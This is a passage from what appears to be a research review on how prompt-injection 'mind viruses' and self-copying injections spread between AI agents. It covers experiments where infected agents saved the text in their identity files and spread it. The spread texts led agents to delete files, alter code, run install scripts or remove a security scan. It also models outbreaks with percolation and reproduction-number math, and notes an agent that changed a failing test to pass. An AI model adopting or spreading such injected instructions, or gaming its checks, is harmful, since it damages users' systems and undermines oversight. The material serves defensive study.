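The second experiment tested repeated hops directly. Two agents took ten turns each and could exchange messages. The software then cleared their running text, leaving only their files. Agents that had saved the infectious text, with directions likely to make them spread it again, went on to meet new partners. The team ran a fixed number of conversations at each hop, usually 20 in its final checks, and divided them equally among the agents infected at the previous hop. The share of conversations that ended in infection estimates the transmission probability for that hop.

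The most important file was the identity file, which describes the agent's character and goals. Agents can edit this file, and the software copies it into their standing instructions at the start of every session. In tests of texts that tell agents to carry out an action, 88% of infected agents saved the text in the identity file and 12% saved it elsewhere.

| Sender | Did not try to spread the text | Tried, but the target did not take it up | Infected the target | Success rate when the sender tried |
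|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1% | 38% | 61% | 62% |
| Later agent, text in identity file | 23% | 22% | 55% | 71% |
| Later agent, text in another file | 68% | 14% | 17% | 55% |

Where agents saved the text affected how often they tried to spread it much more than how often they adopted it. Agents that saved it in their identity file tried to spread it 77% of the time, compared with about 32% for agents that saved it elsewhere. The agents chose where to save it, so some of the gap may reflect how firmly they had already accepted the text. Even so, the gap suggests that making the identity file read-only would be a simple control worth testing, though the team did not test it.

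The later senders infected about half of their targets, weighted by how often each kind of agent occurred. After a small initial drop, the rate stayed fairly steady from hop to hop. At 50% per hop, a single line of infection has about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting ten hops, so long chains depend on each infected agent meeting several others. The later rates are also less certain than they look, because all the agents at late hops descend from a few early successes.

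The team tested five actions. Four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly altering saved code, deleting a user's files, and running an install script from an unknown source. The fifth, stealing secrets, failed on Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. With the install script, some agents saved the text but inspected the script instead of running it as told. An agent can therefore carry a harmful instruction without acting on it, and a monitor that watches only for the harmful action would miss that agent.

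The agents' circumstances affected the rates at different stages of transmission. Agents with coding tasks spread the texts less, mostly because infected agents worked on leftover project files and didn't mention the texts. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted messages less, which reduced adoption. Agents with an empty identity file were easier to infect than those with the default one, but giving an agent a strong personality, such as a pirate's, did not protect it.

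### Messages that change on the way

Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran ideas through chains of up to ten hops and questioned infected agents to test whether they still held the original idea. They often did not. A message about dependence on American technology became one about dependence on a common type of processor and operating system. Another lost its position on the rights of AI systems and kept only the practice of recording and greeting other agents.

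The altered messages spread as well as before, so the transmission probability depends on what counts as the same condition. At the tenth hop, the chain was still spreading strongly if any self-spreading text counts, but it had largely stopped if the agent must still hold the original idea.

Texts that agents copied word for word changed less, and their infection rates held up. Models of infection usually assume that what is transmitted stays the same, which seems reasonable for such copies but not for a message that each agent rewords. Over longer runs, the team also found some evidence that texts adapt, because versions that spread better leave more copies. If so, an infection rate measured at the start could later be too low, even if the attacker does nothing more.

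### What happened on a real social network

The chain setup makes contact easy because the software connects two agents that have little else to do. To test a less favourable setting, the team built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and required the text to travel through posts. The same search found no text that spread there. Agents were more suspicious, other posts competed for their attention, and when agents did respond, their reposts were too diluted to infect others. The only moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash, relied partly on ordinary malware, combining a message with an install script that rewrote the agent's identity file.

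Papadopoulos and colleagues then searched 1.4 million posts from the real Moltbook, up to 18 March 2026. About half belonged to a single spam campaign, which they removed. In the rest, they found about 2,000 attempts by about 400 accounts to start something like a mind virus. One campaign looked like a successful outbreak, but when the team plotted who was posting and when, they found that seven accounts posting in step had produced most of the messages. Some other agents had followed the text's instruction to repost it, but the reposts ended when the seven accounts stopped, and the text had travelled at most one hop from them.

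Another campaign continued a little longer after its main account slowed down, although people who had heard of it may have kept it going. The search began with a list of telltale phrases, so it could have missed subtler cases. The results are still a reason to check the timing of posts before attributing a large number of similar messages to contagion, because a few busy senders can produce just as many.

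### One paragraph of warning

The most effective control in the chain experiment was a one-paragraph warning that the Anthropic and EPFL team added to the end of the agent's identity file. It said that some agents carried self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to comply with requests to do something and pass the request on. With the warning in place, the action texts stopped spreading. Some warned agents persuaded the infected sender to delete the text from its own file.

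The texts in that first test were not designed to get past a warning, so the team ran the search again against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had the warning. They gave the model that revised the texts full records of the failed conversations. After 15 rounds and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one hop. The most successful text made the first hop about 5% of the time.

This is much better evidence than the first result, but its strength depends on how good the search was. The same kind of search had failed to find a file-deletion text that would spread on Haiku 4.5 even without a warning, but a different automated method later found one. The search also produced only texts containing open requests to spread them, which the warning is naturally better suited to stop. The go-between on Microsoft's platform received no such request and carried out what looked like an ordinary task,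 so a warning about self-spreading ideas might not have stopped it.

### OpenAI's self-copying injections

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that lead an agent to copy them into its own output. OpenAI found them with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trains against a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection works, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their original task. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the discovery happened in June, while OpenAI was using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

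*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes such injections in email, files, code comments and the messaging service Slack. In one case, an agent's reply to an email carried the injection back to the sender. In another, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. A third agent removed a security scan from a script that builds software. The vulnerable models in the email and file cases were research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack case used GPT-5.5.

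In each of OpenAI's published examples, a single agent read the injection, adopted it and placed a copy where another agent might find it. None of the examples includes a second agent that read the copy and repeated the process. All the actions were simulated tool calls, and OpenAI saw no effect outside those calls. Neither Cross nor CBINEWS gives a success rate, so the examples show that an agent can copy an injection in this way, but not how often this happens.

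Unlike mind viruses, these injections can spread without the agent holding any belief or seeing itself as spreading anything, since quoting an email in a reply is normal behaviour. This difference matters for defence. OpenAI is responding by adding self-copying to GPT-Red's goals, so that future models encounter such attacks during training.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

Transmission probability depends on the combination of model, message and setting. GPT-5.4 was immune to the idea of AI dominance in the coding teams, but it was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the chains, where the texts were requests for action.

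Some models resisted much better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain even when the team put the text directly into its identity file; it removed the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but began to give way when its identity file was otherwise empty. The evidence for Sonnet 4.6 is stronger because the team also ran a search aimed at that model, which failed even with harmless actions. The texts used on Gemini 3.1 Pro had been evolved against other models, so a search aimed at it might do better.

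A successful fixed attack is more informative than a failed one. GPT-5.4 adopted texts that nobody had tuned for it, so a search aimed at GPT-5.4 would presumably find texts that work at least as well.

How often ordinary prompt injection succeeds depends on the attacker. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A company that relied on the human tests would have thought most of the scenarios safe. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-Red also beat human testers with indirect injections against GPT-5.1.

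Training against such an attacker appears to help. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August 2026 results for three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. Indirect attacks, the kind that can travel between agents, succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. These are shares of attempts, so they cannot be compared with the 84%, which is the share of scenarios where at least one attack worked.

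The indirect figures measure only whether agents adopt a text, not whether they pass it on. If a self-copying text did as well as the average attack on Sol, it would take about 27 contacts to gain one new agent, compared with about two in the mind-virus chains. The number would be higher if some agents adopted the text without passing it on. Whether that is enough for an outbreak depends on how many neighbours each agent has. The figures also come from tests by the company that trained both the attacker and the defender, and an attacker that GPT-5.6 was not trained against could succeed more often.

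## Percolation: when a local compromise can reach much of a network

A planted text that takes hold in one out of 27 contacts will probably die out if each affected agent sends it to five others, but it may keep spreading if each sends it to 50. Percolation theory is used to calculate the threshold between these outcomes. It is named after the way liquid seeps through porous material, and it also applies to simple contagion, in which one contact can be enough to pass something on.

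### Keeping links at random

Percolation models the spread of an attack by keeping each link in the network with the transmission probability, T, and deleting it otherwise. The remaining links join the agents into separate pieces. An attack that starts at one agent eventually reaches every agent in the same piece and none outside it.

*The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) used this equivalence to solve a large class of disease models exactly. The method gives the final size of an outbreak but not its speed, because it depends only on whether each link ever carries the attack. It also assumes that no agent is reinfected after recovering.

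The percolation threshold is the value of T above which one piece holds a fixed share of the agents, however large the network grows, so one seed can reach that share. Below the threshold, every piece is tiny compared with the whole network.

### Counting onward links

Suppose an attack has just reached an agent with k links. It arrived along one of them, so it has k − 1 ways to continue. It can keep spreading if these onward links produce more than one new case on average, that is, if T times the average number of onward links is greater than 1.

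That average is not simply the mean degree minus one. An agent with ten links is at the end of ten links, so an attack that follows links at random arrives there ten times as often as at an agent with one. Each agent therefore has to count in proportion to its degree, and the average number of onward links is the mean of k(k − 1) divided by the mean of k. The threshold is the value of T that makes the product exactly 1:

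threshold = mean degree ÷ (mean squared degree − mean degree)

*Epidemic threshold for the SIS model on random networks* (Parshani, Carmi and Havlin, 2009) uses this count, and Newman derives the same formula with a longer argument. Both assume that the links are random apart from the number each agent has, and that the network is large enough for loops to be rare. An onward link therefore almost never leads back to an agent the attack has already reached.

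Two networks with the same mean degree can have very different thresholds:

| | Every agent has 4 links | 90% have 2 links, 10% have 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | 4 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4 |
| Mean squared degree | 16 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 484 = 52 |
| Average onward links | (16 − 4) ÷ 4 = 3 | (52 − 4) ÷ 4 = 12 |
| Threshold | 1/3 | 1/12 |

The hubs cause the difference in two ways. They make up only a tenth of the agents, but a random link leads to one 55% of the time because they have so many links. An attack that reaches a hub can then spread along 21 other links, compared with one from an ordinary agent. More extreme hubs can lower the threshold further. The 2014 review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* explains that the threshold falls to zero in some networks whose largest hubs keep gaining links as the network grows.

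This calculation assumes that a hub uses each of its links as reliably as any other agent does. Newman shows that if the transmission probability falls in inverse proportion to an agent's number of links, a large outbreak is impossible however the links are distributed. Similarly, in the simplest model in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), extra links no longer lower the threshold once each sender is limited to a fixed number of messages. If each hub in the example could write to only four of its 22 neighbours, the average number of onward contacts would fall from 12 to 2.55. The threshold would rise to 0.39, higher than in the network without hubs.

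### How large an outbreak becomes

In the simplest random network, every pair of agents has the same small chance of a link. The degrees then follow a Poisson distribution, so they scatter around the mean without extreme hubs. If the mean degree is 4, the mean of the squared degrees is 20 and the threshold is 4 ÷ (20 − 4) = 1/4.

Above the threshold, let S be the share of agents in the largest piece. An agent stays outside that piece only if none of its links connects it to the piece. It has four links on average, each of which survives with probability T and leads to the large piece with probability S, so the chance that none does is e^(−4TS). This gives the equation S = 1 − e^(−4TS), which a computer can solve by repeated guessing. Newman's equations do the same for other patterns of degrees. For three networks with mean degree 4, the largest piece holds the following shares of the agents:

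| T | Every agent has 4 links | Poisson | 90% have 2 links, 10% have 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Vanishing | Vanishing | 7% |
| 0.2 | Vanishing | Vanishing | 28% |
| 0.3 | Vanishing | 31% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 80% | 63% |

Below the threshold, a compromise can still spread to several agents, even though it reaches a vanishing share of a large network. In the Poisson network at T = 0.2, the average outbreak affects five agents, whether the network has ten thousand agents or a million. At T = 0.24, just below the threshold, it affects 25.

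Hubs make large outbreaks possible at much lower transmission probabilities, but at T = 0.5 the network with hubs has the smallest outbreak of the three networks. Most of its agents have only two links, so an attack can easily miss them. At T = 0.2, a large outbreak in this network reaches 92% of the hubs but only 21% of the other agents.

A large outbreak isn't certain above the threshold, because the seed may be in one of the small pieces. For a seed chosen at random, the chance of a large outbreak equals S. In the Poisson network at T = 0.3, the attacker therefore has a 31% chance of reaching 31% of the agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this theory to a fleet of agents with random links and points out that the average share affected is the square of S, which is about 10% here.

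### One-way links

Many links between agents run in one direction, as when the Researcher in the office system reports to the Planner and gets no reply. *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks*, by Schwartz, Cohen and colleagues, adapts the formula to such networks. The chance that an attack reaches an agent is proportional to the agent's number of incoming links, and the attack spreads onward through the outgoing links. None of the outgoing links has to be subtracted, because the link that brought the attack does not lead back.

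threshold = mean number of outgoing links ÷ mean of (incoming links × outgoing links)

An agent therefore amplifies an attack only if it both receives from and sends to many others. Suppose that a tenth of the agents in a network have 22 incoming links, a tenth have 22 outgoing links, and all other incoming and outgoing counts are 2. If the same agents have both, the mean product of incoming and outgoing links is 0.1 × 484 + 0.9 × 4 = 52, and the threshold is 4/52, or 1/13. If two different groups have them, the network has the same number of links, but the mean product is 0.2 × 44 + 0.8 × 4 = 12, and the threshold is 1/3.

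Real networks can be close to the dangerous case. Schwartz and colleagues describe the web pages of the University of Notre Dame, which had about 4.6 links in each direction on average. If the numbers of incoming and outgoing links had been unrelated, their mean product would have been about 21. It was about 200, because pages with many incoming links also tended to have many outgoing ones. That higher product gives a threshold of about 0.02.

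When links run one way, an agent's chance of starting a large outbreak can differ from the share of agents the outbreak reaches. An agent that sends a newsletter to thousands of others and reads nothing from them can start an outbreak but can't pass on someone else's. An archive that receives every report and sends nothing will often be compromised but can't spread the attack. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) describes the structure that causes this difference: a core whose members can all reach each other, a group that can reach the core, and a group that the core can reach.

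An analyst who ignores the direction of links can overestimate the danger. *Generalized percolation in random directed networks* distinguishes the point at which links join much of the network, regardless of direction, from the point at which a large core appears. Between these points, the network looks well connected, but an attack that has to follow the direction of the links soon runs out of new agents to reach.

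### Random failure and targeted protection

Percolation can also describe the loss of agents. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), calculated what share of nodes must fail at random before a network breaks into small pieces. For a random network with the Internet's pattern of a few enormous hubs and many small nodes, over 99% of nodes had to fail. Most random failures hit small nodes, so the surviving hubs keep the remaining nodes connected.

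The same network is much weaker if someone chooses which nodes to remove. In *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, Cohen and colleagues showed that removing the small share of nodes with the most connections breaks it up. Even before that happens, messages have to take much longer paths.

A defender trying to stop contagion aims to break up the routes it spreads along. In the network where 10% of agents have 22 links and T = 0.2, we assume that a protected agent can neither catch the attack nor pass it on. To bring this network down to its threshold, the defender has to protect 58% of agents if they are chosen at random, but only about 6% if they are all hubs, which amounts to 61% of the hubs.

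The attacker can use the same information. In this network, an attack that starts at a hub has a 92% chance of becoming a large outbreak, compared with 21% for one that starts at an ordinary agent.

Protecting fewer agents by focusing on the hubs depends on knowing which agents they are, including any that influence others only through shared files. Where links run one way, the total number of links is a poor guide. An agent with 43 incoming links and one outgoing link has the same total as an agent with 22 of each, but multiplying incoming by outgoing links gives 43 for the first and 484 for the second. Removing the hubs instead of protecting them would disrupt the company's own work by cutting off the agents that depend on them.

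### A threshold for collusion

In *Critical Mass*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Jenkins derives critical values of population size, link density and communication bandwidth above which malicious collusion between agents sustains itself. In the model, collusion appears suddenly, much as a large connected piece appears in a random network. Jenkins tested this with simulations of mixed populations of agents, and also derived conditions under which a single compromised agent brings down the whole system.

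The thresholds are derived from a mathematical model, and the simulations support them, but deployed language models may not collude in the way the model assumes. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often real agents join a scheme and how this depends on the number of others already in it.

The onward-link formula applies if one colluding neighbour is enough to recruit an agent. If an agent joins only after several neighbours have joined, the scheme cannot spread through a chain of single contacts, and counting onward links gives the wrong threshold. The scheme's reach could still change suddenly at some other threshold, but finding it would require a different calculation.

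### When silent agents defeat a team of checkers

In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) study a different danger, that agents may fail to answer. Their model divides a task into claims that are each true or false. One agent judges each claim, and other agents, called verifiers, check small groups of claims together. An agent may give no answer, a verifier may give no verdict, and a message may get lost.

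In the paper's example, a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has an arithmetic mistake in step 3. The agents for steps 3 and 4 give no answer, and neither does the verifier for steps 2 to 4. The team can still work out both missing answers from two other verifiers. The verifier for steps 1 and 4 reports a pass, so step 4 must be right. The verifier for steps 1 to 3 reports a failure, and since steps 1 and 2 are known to be right, the mistake must be in step 3.

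If the agent for step 2 had also stayed silent, the failed check could not have shown whether step 2 or step 3 was wrong, so one more dropout would have left both steps unresolved. In a large network, each unresolved claim makes the claims that share a check with it harder to resolve.

Recovery can fail at a sharp threshold. In one standard design, each claim is in three checks, each check covers six claims, and a verifier reports whether the number of true claims among the six is odd or even. If the verifiers and messages never fail, a very large network recovers every claim as long as fewer than about 43% of the agents stay silent. Above that, the share of unresolved claims jumps.

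Most real checks work differently. A software test usually passes only if every part is right, so we learn less from a failure than from a pass. Some claims may then stay unresolved even with perfect verifiers. The threshold becomes the dropout rate at which the share of unresolved claims exceeds a chosen limit.

Where information gets lost also matters. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik calculate that when 40% of the agents in the odd-or-even design are silent, losing 10% of messages leaves 33% of claims unresolved, while losing 10% of the verifiers' verdicts leaves 15%. To recover one claim, a verifier needs messages about the other five and must send one back. All six messages get through about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), whereas a verdict is available 90% of the time. In this design, fixing unreliable messages would therefore help more than fixing equally unreliable verifiers.

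Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove their predictions for very large networks with few short loops. They also simulated artificial networks of 200 to 9,600 claims, and the average results were close to the predictions when the networks had few short loops. When they added short loops to networks of 2,400 claims, the unresolved share rose to as much as 4.7 times the predicted value.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also assume that failures are independent and that every answer an agent gives is correct. This suits a program that checks formal proofs and sometimes runs out of time, but not a language model that confidently gives a wrong answer. The 43% threshold therefore can't be used to estimate how many mistaken or compromised agents a team can tolerate. They match their model to existing systems for proving theorems and writing code, but describe these as illustrations and did not test the model's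 predictions on them.

### Five agents have no threshold

A sharp threshold exists only in the limit of very large networks. In a finite network the sudden jump becomes an S-shaped curve, as *Manifold Percolation* (2025) notes, and in a small team the change is much more gradual.

Suppose that five agents are all linked to each other, so that each has four links. The large-network formula gives a threshold of 1/3. But five agents have only ten links, and a program can go through all 1,024 combinations of kept and deleted links to calculate the exact result for one compromised agent:

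| T | Average number affected, including the seed | Chance that all five are affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 71% |

The risk does not change abruptly at T = 1/3. A team that reduced T from 0.4 to 0.3 would cross the supposed threshold and still have about a one in four chance of losing every agent.

Larger networks also vary around the theoretical result, though less than smaller ones. In Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's simulations with 40% of agents silent and some other losses, the share of claims left unresolved had a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points across networks of 200 claims each and 1.6 points across networks of 5,000.

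### Repeated, clustered and correlated links

*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) describes a real network of 626 agents, most of them built with the open-source software OpenClaw. Two agents on this network must agree to trust each other before they can communicate. On 11 February 2026, the network had 1,567 of these trust links, an average of 5.01 per agent, and the largest hub had 39. There were 13,168 pairs of links that shared an agent. Dividing the number of links by the number of these pairs gives the same result as the onward-link formula, a threshold of 0.12. The threshold would have been 0.25 if all the agents had had about five links each.

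T has to account for everything that passes over a link while the sender is affected, including repeated messages. The indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time, which is well below 0.12. But if each message had an independent 3.77% chance, three messages over the same link would raise T to 0.11 and four would raise it to 0.14. A network could therefore cross its threshold because its agents sent more messages, even if they were just as resistant to attack as before. In practice the attempts would not be independent, so the increase would probably be smaller.

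The 0.12 threshold is only a rough estimate even for this network, because its links are not random. In 38% of the places where two links met, the agents at the far ends were also linked to each other. When an attack spreads inside such a cluster, many of its attempts hit agents it has already reached, which suggests that the true threshold is higher. If well-connected agents tend to link to each other, that lowers the threshold, as *Generalized percolation in random directed networks* explains. The largest connected piece had 412 agents, so an attack that started there could not reach the other 214 through these links, whatever its transmission probability. Because the messages were encrypted, Calin could see only who trusted whom, so these data do not show how often the links carried anything.

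Transmission also varies between senders. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a study of assistants that share documents, a few agents did most of the spreading. Suppose that half of the affected agents in the Poisson network pass a text to all their neighbours and the other half to none. The average T is 0.5, and a large outbreak still reaches 80% of the agents. But the chance that one random seed starts such an outbreak falls from 80% to 40%, because half of all seeds never send anything. *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* shows more generally that when some individuals stay infectious for longer than others, link percolation gives the right threshold and final size but the wrong probability of a large outbreak.

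A shared model causes a more serious error. Imagine that all the agents in the Poisson network run on one model, and that one attack text in five works on it every time while the others never work. A text that works has T = 1 and can reach 98% of the network, even though the average T is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.25 for large outbreaks. This is an extreme case, but the conditions for a milder version are common. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 designs for AI trading systems, and 12 of them used the same family of models.

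T can also change while the system runs. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) treats its single fixed probability as a simplification because agents adapt. In one episode, an agent repaired a failing test by changing it to match the code, which changed how readily the system took in a fault. An estimate of T made before such a change may be wrong afterwards.

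### Where a threshold is useful

The threshold is most informative for large populations of agents that mainly exchange private messages, have few links compared with the size of the population, and run on different models. Personal assistants that exchange mail across many companies might fit this description. Even there, comparing T with the threshold is most reliable when the estimated T is far from it. If the threshold is 0.12, moderate errors in both numbers will not change the conclusion when T is 0.01, but they easily could when T is 0.10.

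For a team of five or ten agents, an exact calculation is easy and more useful. For a few hundred agents with a known map, an analyst can run thousands of simulations, each deleting links from the map at random, and count how many agents each outbreak reaches. This preserves the real clusters and one-way links, and the analyst can make all the agents that run on the same model succeed or fail together.

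A threshold adds little when all the agents read one forum or shared memory, because a single post can reach everyone without a chain of transmissions. The threshold also doesn't account for how much harm each agent can do. In the Poisson network at T = 0.2, the average outbreak affects only five agents, but one of them may be able to move money.

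## Reproduction numbers: spread against repair

Percolation models show how far an attack can travel if nothing intervenes. In a working system, there is usually some intervention, such as an operator resetting an agent, software clearing its memory, or an agent checking a claim and withdrawing it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) distinguishes self-correction, in which an agent abandons its own unsafe course, from quarantine and resets, which are imposed from outside. All of these limit how many other agents an affected agent can reach.

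The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one typical case causes before it is repaired, measured early in a spread. Suppose an affected agent writes to four others a day, and each message has a 10% chance of passing on the flaw. The agent then causes an average of 0.4 new cases a day. If the company resets affected agents after five days on average, R is 0.4 × 5 = 2, and successive rounds average 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 cases. If it resets them after two days, R is 0.8 and each round tends to be smaller than the last. To keep R below one, the company has to find and reset affected agents in less than two and a half days on average.

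When R is below one, the average number of affected agents, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R). That is five agents for an R of 0.8, and fewer than two for an R of 0.4. In large random networks, R is the transmission probability T times the average number of onward links, and the percolation threshold is the value of T at which R equals one. Repairing an agent sooner lowers T, because the agent sends fewer messages over each link before it is reset.

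*On the Dynamics of Deterministic Epidemic Propagation over Networks* (Mei, Mohagheghi and colleagues, 2017) calls R the basic reproduction number while everyone else is still unaffected, and the effective reproduction number at any later point. The effective number falls as fewer unaffected agents remain. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the study of assistants whose users exchange documents, R was 1.3 to 2.1 early in simulations with 30 agents and later dropped below one for this reason.

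### Repair that does not last

A reset often leaves an agent as vulnerable as before, and this changes the outcome even if R stays the same. Suppose R is 2 in a large population where any agent can reach any other. If repair also fixes the flaw, so that an agent cannot catch the same text twice, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents and then ends. If repair only clears the agent's memory, the spread can continue indefinitely, with about 1 − 1/R of the agents affected at any time, which is half when R is 2.

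*AgentWorm* (2026) uses a model of the second kind to project the spread of a text that copies itself from agent to agent. In one set of the paper's tests, no agent got rid of the text by itself, so the projection assumes that people clean 5% of affected agents in each cycle of contacts. With five contacts per agent per cycle, R is between 21 and 32, which would leave 95% to 97% of agents affected.

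The study also considers a case in which people clean half of the affected agents each cycle. By the same formula, R would then be about 1.6 to 2.4, and 36% to 58% of agents would still be affected. People would have to clean between two thirds and four fifths of affected agents each cycle to bring R below one. The chance that a contact succeeds comes from experiments, but the cleaning rate is an assumption. Raising that rate from 5% to 50% divides R by more than 13, so the very high projection is largely a result of how little repair the study assumed.

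### What a one-step test leaves out

Experiments usually measure only part of R. For identical agents, Wu and colleagues define R as the number of handoffs an affected agent makes before it is repaired, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts what it receives. They tested recipients on 20 simulated jobs, such as responding to an incident or releasing software. On ordinary versions of these jobs, the four models in their main comparison took a forbidden action 0% to 5% of the time. When the models took over a job from another agent that was about to take a forbidden action, they took that action 40% to 95% of the time.

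Wu and colleagues warn against treating those percentages as adoption probabilities. Doing so would put R above one at 2.5 handoffs per affected agent for the most resistant model, and at just over one for the least resistant. The test recorded whether an agent carried out the harmful action, but an agent can pass on a plan without carrying it out, or carry it out without telling anyone. The half-finished jobs were also artificial, and the test did not measure how many handoffs agents make or how soon anyone repairs them.

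The low rate at which agents go wrong on ordinary jobs affects how often a spread starts, while R describes only what happens after that. Training agents to go wrong less often reduces the number of first cases, but it lowers R only if it also makes agents less likely to follow another agent's bad plan.

### The largest eigenvalue of a network

Agents in a real network have different numbers of neighbours, so an estimate of R has to account for the topology. Many models do this with the network's largest eigenvalue. If every agent sent a copy of each text it received to all its neighbours, including the one it came from, this eigenvalue would be the factor by which the number of copies grew per round, averaged over many rounds.

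In a ring of 17 agents, each agent has two neighbours, so the number of copies doubles each round and the largest eigenvalue is 2. In a complete network of the same size, each agent has 16 neighbours, so the number grows 16-fold each round. In a star, one central agent is linked to the 16 others, which have no other links. One copy at the centre becomes 16 copies at the edge. Each of these produces one copy back at the centre, so there are still 16 after the second round, and 256 after the third. The number grows 16-fold every two rounds, an average of 4-fold per round.

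Multiplying the largest eigenvalue by the transmission probability gives an estimate of early growth.

| 17 agents | Number of links | Largest eigenvalue | T at which the product reaches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 17 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Star | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Complete network | 136 | 16 | 0.0625 |

The star has one fewer link than the ring, but its product reaches one at half the transmission probability because all its links meet at a hub.

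Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, proved that when the product is below one, the average share of agents affected by an outbreak from a single agent shrinks toward zero as the network grows. If all agents have the same number of links, the average number affected is at most 1 ÷ (1 − the product), the same sum as before. Mei and colleagues describe a similar threshold for agents that can catch the same flaw again after repair: early cases grow if the rate of transmission over a link, multiplied by the largest eigenvalue, exceeds the rate of repair. Their models are approximations that treat the states of neighbouring agents as unrelated.

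### Two classes that keep each other going

Agents also differ in their jobs and in how they respond to one another. *Mathematical epidemiology* explains that when a population has several groups, one has to count new cases separately for each group and record in a matrix how many cases each group causes in every other. R is then the largest eigenvalue of that matrix.

Matsuoka, whose cut sets cover attacks on whole populations of agents, gives an example with two classes of agents and invented numbers. Networked agents can write to shared memory or send messages, while more isolated agents still read some of what the networked ones produce.

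| One affected agent | New networked cases | New isolated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Neither class could sustain a spread by itself, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below one, but the two together can. If 100 networked agents are affected, they cause 75 networked cases and 40 isolated ones, or 115 in total. The next three rounds average 126, 138 and 151 cases. Growth settles at about 9% per round, which matches the largest eigenvalue of 1.092.

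The "typical" case in the definition of R is an average over the mix of new cases once growth has settled. A networked case causes 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.15 new cases, and an isolated one causes 1. About 62% of new cases in the settled mix are networked, so the weighted average is 1.092.

There is a general test for two classes. Call the entries in the first row a and b, and those in the second row c and d. If a and d are both below one, the spread sustains itself exactly when

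b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

Here 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which is more than 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. Following one networked case around the loop shows why the test works. Within its own class, it leads to 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 cases, including itself. Those four cause 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated cases, which grow to 1.6 ÷ 0.55, or about 2.9, within the isolated class. These cause 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 networked cases. Each trip around the loop turns one networked case into 1.6, so the spread continues.

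Matsuoka then adds controls that isolate messages, quarantine imported files, prevent changes to stored state and remove affected agents faster. The rows of the matrix become (0.35, 0.08) and (0.10, 0.12), and R falls to 0.381. One networked case then leads to about 1.7 cases in total, including itself. A much smaller change, halving only the 0.40 in the original matrix, would also have brought R below one, to 0.964, though spread within each class would be unchanged.

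Reducing every entry in the matrix by a tenth would lower R from 1.092 to 0.98, so a real estimate would need to be quite precise to show whether R is above one. The matrix also omits cases that no affected agent caused. A poisoned software release can reach thousands of agents at once even if R is zero.

The two-class test also works with assistants as one class and documents as the other. Each class infects only the other, so a and d are zero and the test becomes b × c > 1. If an infected assistant writes an average of 0.5 infected documents before its reset, and each document infects three readers, the product is 1.5. Faster resets lower the first factor but not the second, and documents already in circulation can reinfect the same assistants until someone finds and removes them. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document infected new readers over 41 time steps and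 was the source, directly or through later documents, of 22 of the 30 infections in its run.

### Four states of a false claim

An agent that receives a false claim may reject it, or accept it and later correct itself. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, by Niu, Shu and Zhao, includes these possibilities in a model of how one false claim spreads through a network. Each agent is in one of four states, which an observer can identify from its messages.

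| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Susceptible | The agent's current record contains neither the claim nor a correction |
| Exposed | The agent has received the claim but has not stated it or passed it on |
| Infectious | The agent states the claim, uses it or passes it on as true |
| Corrected | The agent has explicitly rejected the claim and still has the correction |

An exposed agent either adopts the claim or rejects it, and an infectious agent may later correct itself. A susceptible agent can also check the facts before the claim arrives and go straight to the corrected state. A corrected agent can lose its correction and become susceptible again, so a memory reset could do harm as well as good.

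If all agents are alike, R is the product of four numbers:

1. the share of agents that are susceptible before the claim appears
2. the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim instead of rejecting it
3. the average number of exposures an infectious agent sends over one link before its correction
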